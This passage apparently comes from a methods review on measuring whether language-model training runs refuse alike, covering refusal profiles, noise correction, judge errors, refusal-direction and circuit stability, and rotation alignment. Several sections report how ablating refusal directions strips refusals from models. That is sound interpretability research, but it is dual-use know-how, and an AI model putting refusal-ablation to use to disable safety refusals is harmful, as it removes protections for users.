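Reasoning models need extra care because they write a chain of thought before answering, and whether they refuse may depend on what they write. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) generated five chains for each prompt and five answers from each chain, to separate variation between chains from variation between answers that follow the same chain. Someone comparing two runs should generate a new chain for every sample, because twenty answers that all follow one chain could make a model look more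 consistent than it is.

### Choosing the prompts

Chang and colleagues used 1,240 plainly harmful requests, 3,212 jailbreaks and 1,774 harmless requests. They removed prompts that overlapped heavily with the post-training data, since a model might refuse those only because it had seen them in training.

Plainly harmful requests make models look more alike than they are. Across the full study, pairs of models trained on the same data had an average profile correlation of 0.890 on these requests and 0.811 on jailbreaks. A set of requests that every model refuses would be even less informative, because the models' profiles would be flat, leaving no variation to correlate.

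Models that refuse harmful requests at similar rates can differ more on harmless ones. The twelve models with non-refusal rates of 46% to 51% on jailbreaks had rates of 57% to 74% on harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B with three recipes and two seeds for each. The largest difference between seeds was 8.0 percentage points for refusals of harmless prompts, but only 2.3 points for unsafe responses to harmful ones. With only two seeds per recipe, these figures are at best a rough estimate of the variation.

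The test should also include harmless prompts, many of them similar to harmful ones, because these can reveal a difference in mechanism. One model might refuse because it detects harmful intent, and another because it reacts to words such as "kill". Both would refuse to help with a murder, but only the second would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

### Correcting correlations for sampling noise

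Even two identical models would have a measured profile correlation below 1, because each rate comes from a limited number of responses. The psychologist Charles Spearman studied the same problem in mental testing. Spearman (1910) argued that an estimated correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves. Spearman's correction divides the measured correlation $r$ by a term that reflects the noise in both sets of measurements:

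$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, a short note on the method, defines reliability as the proportion of the observed variance that does not come from measurement error. If both reliabilities are 1, there is no measurement error and the correction changes nothing.

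To estimate a model's reliability, Chang and colleagues split its 20 responses to each prompt into two sets of ten and calculated a profile from each set. The correlation between these two profiles, $h$, shows how well the model agrees with itself. Since ten responses are noisier than 20, they then used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full profile:

$$\rho=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

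Suppose the two half-profiles have a correlation of 0.896 in each of two models. Each model's reliability is then $2\times0.896/1.896\approx0.945$, which is typical of the models in the study. The measured correlation between same-base pairs averaged 0.930 among the twelve models described above. The correction gives

$$\frac{0.930}{\sqrt{0.945\times0.945}}\approx0.984$$

Most of the apparent disagreement between these models was therefore sampling noise. A second set of twelve models shows how the method handles models that should be nearly identical. Chang and colleagues made them by repeating each original model's post-training with the same seed, changing only how the graphics processors divided the work. The correlation between originals and repeats averaged 0.945 before correction and 0.9999 after it. The remaining gap between 0.984 and 1 in same-base pairs is therefore probably a small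 but real effect of the seed.

A corrected correlation is an estimate and can come out slightly above 1, as it did for some of the repeated models. It also becomes unstable when reliability is low, because the formula then divides by a small number. The correction accounts only for random errors. If a judge always mistakes a certain kind of refusal for an answer, the mistake appears in both halves of the responses and counts as part of the model's behaviour.

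### Profiles of 150 models

The full experiment by Chang and colleagues used 25 pretraining datasets, which they call data recipes. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter base models pretrained with different seeds and post-trained each one twice, again with different seeds. All 150 resulting models went through the same SFT and DPO stages, based on Tülu 3. The table gives the average corrected correlations on jailbreak prompts.

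| What two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model (same-base pair) | 0.984 |
| Only the pretraining data (same-data pair) | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Same-base pairs ranged from 0.966 to 0.994 and same-data pairs from 0.716 to 0.857, so every same-base pair was more similar than any same-data pair.

A correlation of 0.811 is only slightly higher than the 0.779 found between models that share neither a base model nor a data recipe. Much of this agreement arises because some requests are easier to refuse than others and some jailbreak templates work on almost every model. Chang and colleagues estimated this effect using 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 91 templates with one of 300 harmful requests. After they subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the correlation was still 0.946 for same-base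 pairs, but it fell to 0.421 for same-data pairs and 0.365 for models that shared neither.

Disagreements between same-base pairs were also milder. When one model refused a prompt less than 90% of the time, its same-base partner did too in 75% of cases. In almost all the other cases, the two models' refusal rates differed modestly but fell on opposite sides of 90%, and some of these differences were due to sampling noise. Reversals, in which one model refused a prompt at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, occurred once in 240,825 same-base comparisons, compared with about once in 500 for same-data pairs.

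Same-base pairs seem to match because they share the trained base model itself. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixed the initial weights and data order but not the rounding errors. Models built on different copies of this run had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for same-data pairs from that recipe. Sharing just the initial weights or just the data order made no detectable difference.

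All these comparisons keep the safety data fixed. In another test, the researchers replaced the safety examples in SFT with the same number from other public datasets and left DPO unchanged. Models with the same base but different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for pairs trained on identical safety examples and 0.470 for models that differed in both base model and safety data. The original set included about 10,000 refusals of harmless prompts and the replacement had none, so we can't attribute the drop only to the phrasing of the refusals.

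Same-base pairs are the natural place to look for runs that refuse alike when studying mechanisms. The two models in a typical same-data pair refuse differently. Chang and colleagues also measured refusal directions in some of these models, but an internal difference between two same-data models could be the cause of their different refusals.

### Errors made by the judge

The non-refusal rates in this study are too high because WildGuard, the model that labelled the responses, often labelled refusals as non-refusals. By its labels, the average non-refusal rate on jailbreak prompts across the 150 models was 52.8%. Chang and colleagues checked 400 responses by hand and found that only about half of those labelled as non-refusals were correctly labelled, though WildGuard missed very few actual non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowered the average to 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 23.0%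 to 32.4%.

Two models with the same base often write nearly identical responses. The judge may then make the same mistake on both, which would make their profiles look more similar than they are. This is a greater danger than the judge inflating every model's rates by the same factor, which would not change the correlations.

To test this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses without knowing which model had written them or how WildGuard had labelled them. The responses came from four models, which form two same-base pairs and four same-data pairs, on 100 jailbreak prompts. With the human labels, the average correlation was 0.635 for the same-base pairs and 0.479 for the same-data pairs, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard's labels gave a difference of 0.203 on the same responses. Both human-label correlations are low because each model had only three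 responses per prompt and the researchers did not correct for noise.

So the judge did not create the gap between the two kinds of pair, but it may have enlarged it. The test covers only four models, and its interval is wide. The two labellers also disagreed systematically about what counts as a refusal, though each one's labels gave a positive difference. With a second automatic judge, Qwen3Guard, same-base pairs also scored well above the other kind across all 150 models, at 0.987 against 0.842. I am therefore more confident about which kind of pair scores higher than about the exact size of the gap.

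### Further training as an extra test

Models that refuse at similar rates can diverge after more training, as two branches did in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. One branch ended its pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. The researchers then gave both the same DPO training on general preference data that did not target safety. The web branch's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety branch's by 24.0.

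The researchers saw a similar difference when they used reinforcement learning to teach both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached an accuracy of about 59%, but refusal fell 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch.

It is less clear how closely the branches matched before this training, because the researchers compared average refusal rates, not refusal profiles. They took one response per prompt at temperature 0 and counted it as a refusal if its opening contained one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot". This method can't distinguish a model that nearly always refuses a prompt from one that refuses it only slightly more often than not.

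Their statistical case for a match is also weak. They ran each branch with three seeds and found no significant difference between the safety branch and any other after SFT. A test with so few seeds can easily miss a real difference. The comparison with the web branch gave a p-value of 0.069, and a joint test of all six branches gave an F statistic of 3.3, just above the usual 5% threshold of about 3.1 for a test of this size. A comparison of full profiles might have revealed a difference before DPO began.

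The researchers took some internal measurements but did not identify a mechanism. Using one seed, they found that DPO changed both branches' weights by almost the same amount and their internal activations by similar amounts. Activations along a refusal direction did not clearly separate the branches. These checks make it unlikely that the safety branch kept more of its refusals simply because DPO barely changed it. They did not run ablations to find out what either branch's refusals depended on.

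Further training is still a useful test for two runs with matching profiles. The experimenter gives copies of both models the same additional training, repeats it with several seeds and compares the profiles again. If the two models' profiles diverge more than those from repeated training of a single model, the original models must have differed in a way the first comparison missed. They might still share a refusal mechanism, but with a wider margin between refusing and complying in one of them. If the profiles remain similar, a shared mechanism becomes somewhat more likely, but other kinds of training could still make them diverge.

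### A working definition of matched behaviour

No two runs behave identically on every possible prompt, so a claim of identical behaviour has to state what was tested and how large a difference it allows. The following definition is strict enough to rule out typical same-data pairs:

- **Prompts:** The experimenter fixes the set in advance and removes prompts that overlap with either run's training data. It contains at least 500 plainly harmful requests, 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
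- **Sampling:** Each model answers every prompt 20 times at temperature 1, with the same instructions, chat format and length limit. One judge labels all the responses, and people check a sample from both models.
- **Tolerance:** For each kind of prompt, the average refusal rates differ by less than 3 percentage points and the corrected profile correlation is above 0.95. The 95% intervals for both measurements must lie entirely within these limits. There is also no prompt that one model refuses at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%.

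The limits are conventions, but results from Chang and colleagues support them. When they repeated post-training with the same seed, average refusal rates on each source of prompts moved by at most 2.2 points, so a limit of 3 points is only slightly above the variation between reruns. The correlation limit of 0.95 falls between the lowest correlation for a same-base pair and the highest for a same-data pair. These figures come from one-billion-parameter models, and the correlations come from jailbreak prompts. For other models, an experimenter can set the limits by repeating one post-training run with the same seed and measuring how much the copy differs from the original.

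Requiring the whole interval to lie within the limits also prevents a small experiment from passing just because it has too little data. Using fewer prompts or seeds widens the interval and makes it harder to claim a match, whereas in an ordinary significance test it makes it easier to find no difference.

Some same-base pairs would probably fail this test. Chang and colleagues post-trained one of their base models with four seeds, and every pair of the resulting models had a corrected correlation above 0.98 on jailbreaks. Two of the four had average rates within about 1 point of each other on all three kinds of prompt. Another two differed by 3.7 points on jailbreaks and 7.6 points on harmless requests. The first two are good candidates for comparing mechanisms. An internal difference between the other two might only explain why one refuses more harmless requests.

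## Measuring the uncertainty within one model

Suppose two runs pass the test for matched behaviour, and their refusal directions have a cosine similarity of 0.90. The runs may represent refusal slightly differently, or two estimates of the same direction, each made with a few dozen prompts, may differ by that much. To find out, the experimenter has to estimate the direction several times in one run and measure how much the estimates differ. Ablation results and lists of important components need the same check.

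### Repeating the analysis on one checkpoint

A within-model baseline is the spread of results from repeating an analysis on a single checkpoint. The experimenter can repeat it in five ways, each of which reveals a different source of error:

1. Run the whole analysis again with the same weights and prompts. The two estimates of the direction should have a cosine of almost exactly 1, since only rounding errors can change them. Refusal rates after ablation may still vary if the model samples its responses or the judge is inconsistent.
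2. Split the harmful and harmless prompts into random halves, estimate a direction from each half and compare the two. Many random splits give a distribution of cosines.
3. Estimate the direction from prompts written by other people for other purposes. Two halves of one set share its topics and phrasing, so splitting it can't reveal how much those matter.
4. Vary the layer and token position. The usual search returns a single layer and position, and a slightly different set of prompts might change its choice. If the search alternates between layers 11 and 12 in one model, finding layer 11 in one run and layer 12 in another is no evidence of a difference. To compare two runs, the experimenter should read both directions at the same layer and position.
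5. Bootstrap the component rankings. This means drawing prompts at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original, then measuring each component's effect again. If an attention head ranks among the top three in 950 of 1,000 such repeats, its importance is well established. A head that ranks anywhere from 4th to 30th could easily drop out of a second run's top ten by chance.

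Both runs need this treatment, because the estimates may be noisier in one than in the other.

### How much a refusal direction depends on its prompts

*RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the loss of refusal in modified versions of a model by comparing their activations with the original model's refusal direction. The score would be unreliable if that direction changed much with the choice of prompts, so the researchers estimated it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from five sets of prompts, each with 11 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The cosine similarity between the directions from two sets, averaged over layers 22 to 30, had a mean of 0.939 across the ten pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.037 and a range from 0.888 to 0.974.

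This is good agreement for such small sets, but the spread is uncertain. Each set appears in four of the ten pairs, so one unusual set could account for most of the low values. The researchers also chose layers where harmful and harmless requests were well separated, and the direction may be less stable in other layers.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports similar tests on Gemma-2-9B-IT. The researchers repeatedly sampled 32 harmful prompts and 32 harmless ones from the same source and estimated a direction from each sample. The average cosine between these directions ranged from 0.956 to 0.990, depending on the source. Some of these figures are probably too high because the samples overlapped. The hate-speech category, for example, had at most 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 must have shared at least 14.

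A pool of nearly 20,000 prompts gave a cleaner test. Directions from 100 small samples, again with 32 prompts of each kind, had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole pool. If the errors in two small samples are independent, the cosine between their directions should be about $0.96\times0.96\approx0.92$. When the researchers compared repeated estimates with each other, the average cosine was 0.92.

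Larger samples reduce the error. The Spearman–Brown formula, used above to estimate the reliability of refusal profiles, also works here in its general form. If two independent estimates have an average cosine $c$, using $k$ times as many prompts for each should raise it to about

$$c_k=\frac{kc}{1+(k-1)c}$$

With 128 prompts of each kind, as in the study by Arditi and colleagues, $k$ is 4 and the expected cosine rises from 0.92 to about 0.98.

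Directions for other behaviours may need more data. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from small samples with a direction estimated from 500 pairs of activations, across 36 datasets. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with about 100 pairs and 0.95 with about 150.

Taking prompts from a different source can change the estimated direction much more than resampling does. In Gemma, with the same model, layer and token position, directions from the large pool had an average cosine similarity of only 0.70 with one estimated from XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

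### Whether a cosine of 0.90 shows a difference

Suppose repeated estimates within each of two runs match those of Huang and colleagues, with a mean cosine of 0.939 and a standard deviation of 0.037. The experimenter estimates run A's direction from one prompt set and run B's from another, and the two directions have a cosine of 0.90. This is about one standard deviation below the within-model mean and above the lowest within-model value, 0.888, so it is no evidence that the runs differ.

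An average of 0.90 over many comparisons would be more informative. Five prompt sets give 20 ways to pair a set in run A with a different set in run B. If those 20 cosines average 0.90, Spearman's correction for noise gives

$$\frac{0.90}{\sqrt{0.939\times0.939}}\approx0.96$$

The best estimate of the angle between the underlying directions is then about 17 degrees. To check that one odd prompt set isn't causing the gap between 0.90 and 0.939, the experimenter can leave out each set in turn and recalculate both averages. If the gap persists every time, the runs probably differ a little, although using more than five sets would make this much more convincing.

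The baseline also has to match the comparison. If the experimenter uses the same prompts in both runs, two identical models will have a cosine of 1, even with few prompts. A cosine of 0.90 then shows that the two models respond differently to those prompts, even though 0.90 is within the spread for different prompt sets. The difference might still be specific to those prompts, so the next step is to repeat the comparison with the other sets.

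Sample size matters for the same reason. An average of 0.90 between runs would be unremarkable with 32 prompts of each kind and a baseline of 0.92, but it would be a clear difference with 128 of each and a baseline of 0.98.

### Several refusal directions in one model

The prompts so far were all meant to capture the same kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares directions for 11 categories of request. Some are harmful, such as requests for hate speech or help with a crime. Others call for a different kind of refusal because they leave out necessary information, treat the model as a person or ask for something it can't do.

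In Gemma, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, with the directions for hate speech and crime the closest pair. A general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests. These differences are much too large to be sampling noise.

The researchers then steered three models by adding each direction to their activations. At the highest strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. They conclude that the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses. But differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. In the other two models, the directions differed even at the highest strength. The direction for incomplete requests made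 Llama refuse 65% of harmful prompts and Qwen 50%, while every other direction made both models refuse at least 88%.

The directions differed more clearly in the style of refusal they produced. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, a judge model classified all its refusals as appeals to its own limitations, such as being unable to act in the physical world. Several of the safety directions produced only refusals based on harm or ethics. The pattern was less consistent in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced safety refusals.

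These styles could just reflect the prompts' topics. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep their topics but invite another kind of refusal, then estimated new directions from the rewritten prompts. In four of six cases, steering along the new direction made the intended kind of refusal more common. The directions therefore seem to carry some information about the reason for refusing, though the evidence comes from only 50 test prompts.

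A model's refusal direction is an average over whatever refusals the experimenter chose to include. Arditi and colleagues' search returns a single direction whether or not others exist. A comparison of two runs should use the same mix of refusal categories for both, and preferably report each category separately. Otherwise, a low cosine similarity between their directions may only mean that one prompt set had more requests with missing information.

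Ablation results can vary even more than the directions do. The researchers ablated each direction and counted how many previously refused prompts the model stopped refusing. In Gemma, ablating a direction from a single category stopped refusal on at most about 14% of these prompts, although adding any of these directions could make the model refuse almost everything. A direction can therefore trigger refusal even if refusal doesn't depend on it.

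In their summary, the researchers report that a direction built from all 11 categories affected 87% of refusals in Qwen, 70% in Llama and 81% in Gemma. Their detailed results show that these figures came from directions built in other ways, and that two of the three are the best of five random samples. The directions built from equal numbers of prompts in each category affected, on average, 35%, 38% and 46% of refusals.

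In one Qwen checkpoint, five random samples of 33 harmful prompts gave directions that affected between 17% and 64% of refusals when ablated. In one Gemma checkpoint, two directions from the same dataset, each estimated from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts but filtered differently, affected 2% and 76% of refusals when ablated.

Such variation could explain why the Tülu SFT model kept refusing after Du and colleagues ablated its direction. A search that tests many candidates and keeps the most effective one should give more consistent results than computing a direction from one small sample. Even so, ruling out an unlucky choice of direction would require repeating the search in the SFT model with new prompts.

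### Repeated searches for a circuit

Circuit searches can be even less stable, because they involve thousands of separate decisions about which connections to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose copying experiment appears above, used an algorithm called ACDC, which replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt and removes the connection if the model's output barely changes. They ran it three times for each group of common or rare tokens, sampling new sequences each time but keeping the model and settings the same.

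The table shows the average overlap between circuits, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

| Model | Same token group | Different token groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the 1.4B model, the circuits found for common and rare tokens share little more than a third of their connections. Two searches for the same group overlap only slightly more (middle column), so the low overlap between groups doesn't by itself show that the model uses very different circuits for them. The gap between the columns is statistically reliable in every model but never larger than 0.032.

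Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. A circuit from one search kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy when tested on the sequences from another search for the same group. The researchers also added connections found in only one group's circuits to a core shared by all the groups. These connections improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from.

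They also tested the models without relying on the circuits, by taking the residual stream from a prompt in one group and inserting it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, this made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same group. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found different circuits that worked across groups, but it did not include the swapping test.

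They recommend running at least three searches and keeping the connections that most of them find. For models with a billion or more parameters, they suggest at least five.

### Changing the method of analysis

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked more broadly whether two competent analysts would describe the same model in the same way if each made reasonable choices of method. Using GPT-2 small and the name-completion task, Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to ablate them, how to judge the resulting circuit and how strict to be about its size. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold set in advance.

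The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Mahale also used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short description of its size and the layers it mainly used. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different descriptions 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits mainly used early layers and 44% late ones. No single choice explained most of the disagreement. Fixing the metric used to judge circuits reduced the disagreement most, but 59% of pairs still had different descriptions.

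Differences in circuit size account for much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the descriptions, it fell to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. The searches were therefore finding something real, but not consistently enough to identify the important layers.

Mahale argues that these circuits are not interchangeable. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of examples, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

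Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the data, whereas Mahale also changed the method. Zeroing activations and replacing them can give different results, as they did in Yavuz's test on capital cities, so the two methods could identify different parts of the same mechanism.

The circuits also differed in quality. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections, and accuracy ranged from about 51% to 95% across these sizes. A circuit that gets only half the examples right may be missing most of the mechanism. Differences in size also distort the overlap figure. If a 10-connection circuit lies entirely within a 10,000-connection one, their overlap is only 0.1%, and such pairs make up 18% of Mahale's comparisons.

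Poor circuits can't fully explain the low kappa, because it stayed below 0.05 even at the sizes with high accuracy. Another possible cause is the choice of test prompts. The seed in Mahale's study determines which prompts an analysis samples, and the paper does not specify whether each pair of circuits was scored on the same prompts. If the prompts differed, even two identical circuits could have a kappa near 0.

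The studies' results may also differ less than their conclusions suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, well above 60%. But these circuits averaged between 88% and 96% accuracy, and two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% of examples at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher one. Their kappa could therefore be low too. Moving connections and activations between groups provides better evidence that those circuits are interchangeable, but Mahale did not run those tests.

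Neither study examined refusal, and Mahale's covers only one model and one task. Still, they make it risky to conclude that two runs use different refusal mechanisms just because one circuit is mainly in early layers and the other in late layers. Mahale obtained both descriptions from a single set of weights. An experimenter comparing runs should use the same method for both, confirm that each circuit performs the task, and compare circuits of similar size. If the runs differ more than repeated searches within either run do, the experimenter should then check whether the difference also appears with a second method.

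## Comparing runs that differ only in their random seed

Shuffling the examples differently is the smallest change an experimenter can make to refusal training. Chang and colleagues did this for the twelve models described earlier, using four post-training seeds for each of three base models. Any two models with the same base refuse almost the same prompts, so a large difference in their internals would mean that they refuse alike through different mechanisms.

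### Four shuffles of the same refusal data

Chang and colleagues found each model's refusal direction with the search that Arditi and colleagues used. They searched 16 layers and the seven tokens between the request and the reply, excluding candidates with large side effects where they could. They then ablated the chosen direction and counted how often the model failed to refuse plainly harmful requests.

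They also ablated each model's direction in another model with the same base. The table's last column gives the relative effect of the partner's direction, which is the rise in non-refusal it causes divided by the rise the model's own direction causes.

| Base model | Locations chosen for the four seeds | Non-refusal before ablation | After ablating own direction | Relative effect of partner's direction |
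|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 9, token 1 (three seeds); layer 10, token 7 | 22–25% | 95–97% | 0.99–1.02 |
| 2 | Layer 9, token 2; layer 9, token 7; layer 11, token 6 (two seeds) | 28–30% | 80–98% | 0.81–1.26 |
| 3 | Layer 10, token 1 (three seeds); layer 11, token 1 | 27–28% | 88–98% | 0.87–1.17 |

The relative effect averaged 1.007, so a partner's direction worked about as well as the model's own. Ablating a random direction in three of the models changed non-refusal by at most 2.5 percentage points.

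The spread from 0.81 to 1.26 mostly reflects how effective each direction was, not differences between the models. In base model 3, for example, the seed 2 direction raised non-refusal to 87.6% in its own model and to about 88.5% in the seed 1 model. The seed 1 model's own direction reached 97.7%, so the relative effect there was only 0.87. Working back from the published ratios in this way shows that each of the twelve directions had the same effect, to within 2 percentage points, in its own model and in its partner.

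The location the search chose was much less stable. For seeds 1 and 4 of base model 1, the closely matched pair from the discussion of refusal profiles, it chose layer 9 and the first token in one model, and layer 10 and the last token in the other. Yet ablating the seed 1 direction in the seed 4 model had a relative effect of 0.99, so different locations don't by themselves show that two runs refuse in different ways.

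Chang and colleagues compared all twelve directions at one location, layer 11 and the sixth token. Directions from models with the same base had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, an angle of about 19 degrees. Because every model received the same instructions, this suggests that shuffling the examples changes the direction slightly, at least as measured on those instructions.

Refusal depended less on the direction at this shared location in the four models built on base model 1 than in the other eight. Ablating the direction raised non-refusal to between 43% and 51% in those four and to at least 90% in the others, so the effect varied with the base model rather than the seed.

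These models nearly meet the standard of "same direction in the same coordinates", but the ablation test has two weaknesses. First, most of the directions removed nearly all refusals, so the test can barely distinguish one good direction from another. The weaker directions are better evidence because they were weak in both models. Second, no candidate met the limit on side effects in five of the models, including all four built on base model 1. The researchers dropped the limit for those five, so part of the effect in them may not be specific to refusal. The researchers also did not compare attention heads or MLP blocks, so the two runs could still produce or use the direction through different components.

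### Orders of tasks and orders of files

Results have also been consistent across seeds in runs with more sources of randomness. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) started with two chat models that already refused, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used LoRA to fine-tune each on code completion, German summarization and science questions, one task after another. In some runs they mixed 500 safety examples into each task and trained the model either to imitate the example answers or to match the original model's output scores on them.

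The researchers repeated one task order with three seeds and ablated each final model's own refusal direction. In the Llama models trained to imitate safe answers, ablation removed 6% of refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds. In those trained to match the original model's scores, it removed 69%, the same as in the original Llama model, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Imitation training thus made refusal depend less on the measured direction in all three runs. The researchers measured the direction at only one layer and one token, so refusal may have come to depend on a direction at another layer or token.

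Results varied much more between seeds for Mistral models trained only on the three tasks. Ablation increased their refusals by an average of 26%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Before ablation, these models refused only about nine of the 60 test prompts (15%), so two or three extra refusals would shift the percentage change by 20 to 30 points. The spread is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism.

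The order of whole tasks mattered far more than the seed. Llama models trained only on the tasks complied with between 20% and 52% of harmful requests, depending on which of six orders was used. Orders that ended with science questions led to the most compliance. Three seeds of a single order averaged 41.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. When the researchers combined both kinds of safety training, compliance ended between 0.8% and 2.1% for all six orders. A random shuffle spreads every kind of example through the whole run, so it should behave more like a change of seed than a change of task order.

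Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tried to test directly whether the order of refusal examples matters. They trained five models on SFT files with various proportions of refusals, arranged in four orders: harmless examples first, refusals first, interleaved, and random. They scored each model by its refusal rate on harmful prompts minus that on harmless ones. The random order scored highest in 4 of 15 comparisons, about what chance would give with four options.

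This null result doesn't show whether order matters, because the training software reshuffled the examples by default. The four labels described the order of examples in the files, but the models may not have seen them in that order, so the comparison may have been between random shuffles. Repeating the selected SFT runs with three seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.6 points for refusals of harmless prompts and 1.1 points for refusals of harmful ones.

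DPO gave a more worrying result. One Llama run with a file labelled "benign first" refused 29.5% of harmless prompts, while a run with a file labelled "harmful first" refused 74.8%. Zbib and colleagues ran only one seed for each and did not control the order in which examples reached the model, so they treat the gap as a sign of fragility rather than an effect of order. Anyone testing the effect of order should record the order actually used in training.

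### Refusal directions from separate pretraining runs

A new pretraining run has a much larger effect on the refusal direction. Among Chang and colleagues' twelve models, pairs trained on the same data had refusal directions with a mean cosine of −0.021 at layer 11 and the sixth token. No pair's cosine exceeded 0.046 in absolute value, and random directions would give similar values.

Swapping directions between models without any adjustment had almost no effect. Each model received the direction from a donor model with a different base but the same post-training seed. The relative effect ranged from −0.018 to 0.025, no better than ablating a random direction.

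The rotation symmetry described earlier would produce this, and work on other models suggests that such rotations are common. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann compared nine Pythia-70m models from separate pretraining runs, using a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of features) trained on one of them. When applied to the other models, the autoencoder rebuilt most middle-layer activations worse than predicting their average would. After a fitted rotation, it accounted for 85% to 99% of their variance. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

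McCann also found that adding one Pythia model's steering vectors to another without rotating them changed the second model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first's. The paper calls this "inverted" transfer, but it uses KL divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities changed, not whether they moved in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues saw no similar effect when they ablated unrotated refusal directions. The two results are compatible because removing another model's direction takes away very little if the model's activations hardly vary along it, while adding another model's vector can push the activations well outside their usual range.

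### Aligning two models with a rotation

If two models do use different coordinates, an experimenter can try to undo the difference before swapping directions. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that brings one model's activations as close as possible to another's. The experimenter runs both models on the same text, subtracts each model's average activation and stores the results as the columns of two matrices, $X_s$ for the source model and $X_t$ for the target. The alignment is

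$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\;\lVert RX_s-X_t\rVert_F$$

The Frobenius norm, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $R$ minimizes the total squared distance between paired activations. The condition $R^{\top}R=I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, give the standard solution, which uses a singular value decomposition:

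$$X_tX_s^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad R=UV^{\top}$$

The decomposition splits a matrix into two orthogonal matrices, $U$ and $V^{\top}$, and a diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ that only stretches. Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives a map that preserves every length and angle.

We can test this on the earlier pair of two-dimensional models, where the second is a copy of the first after a quarter turn. Suppose four tokens of harmless text have the activations (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the first model. The second model's activations are then (0, −2), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Both sets already average to zero, and the calculation gives

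$$X_tX_s^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\-8&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Applying $R$ to the first model's refusal direction, (3, 4), gives (4, −3), which is the second model's refusal direction, even though neither direction was used to fit $R$.

Chang and colleagues fitted a rotation for each donor and target using 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions that they had not used to estimate the directions. As a control, they fitted a second map to mismatched prompts, pairing each activation in one model with an activation from a different prompt in the other. They decided in advance to count a rotated direction as working if its relative effect was at least 0.5 and exceeded the mismatched map's by at least 0.3.

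| Direction ablated in the target model | Mean relative effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| From the same base model, unrotated | 1.007 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| From another base model, unrotated | 0.003 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| From another base model, rotated | 0.903 | 0.43 to 1.20 |
| From another base model, mismatched map | 0.043 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

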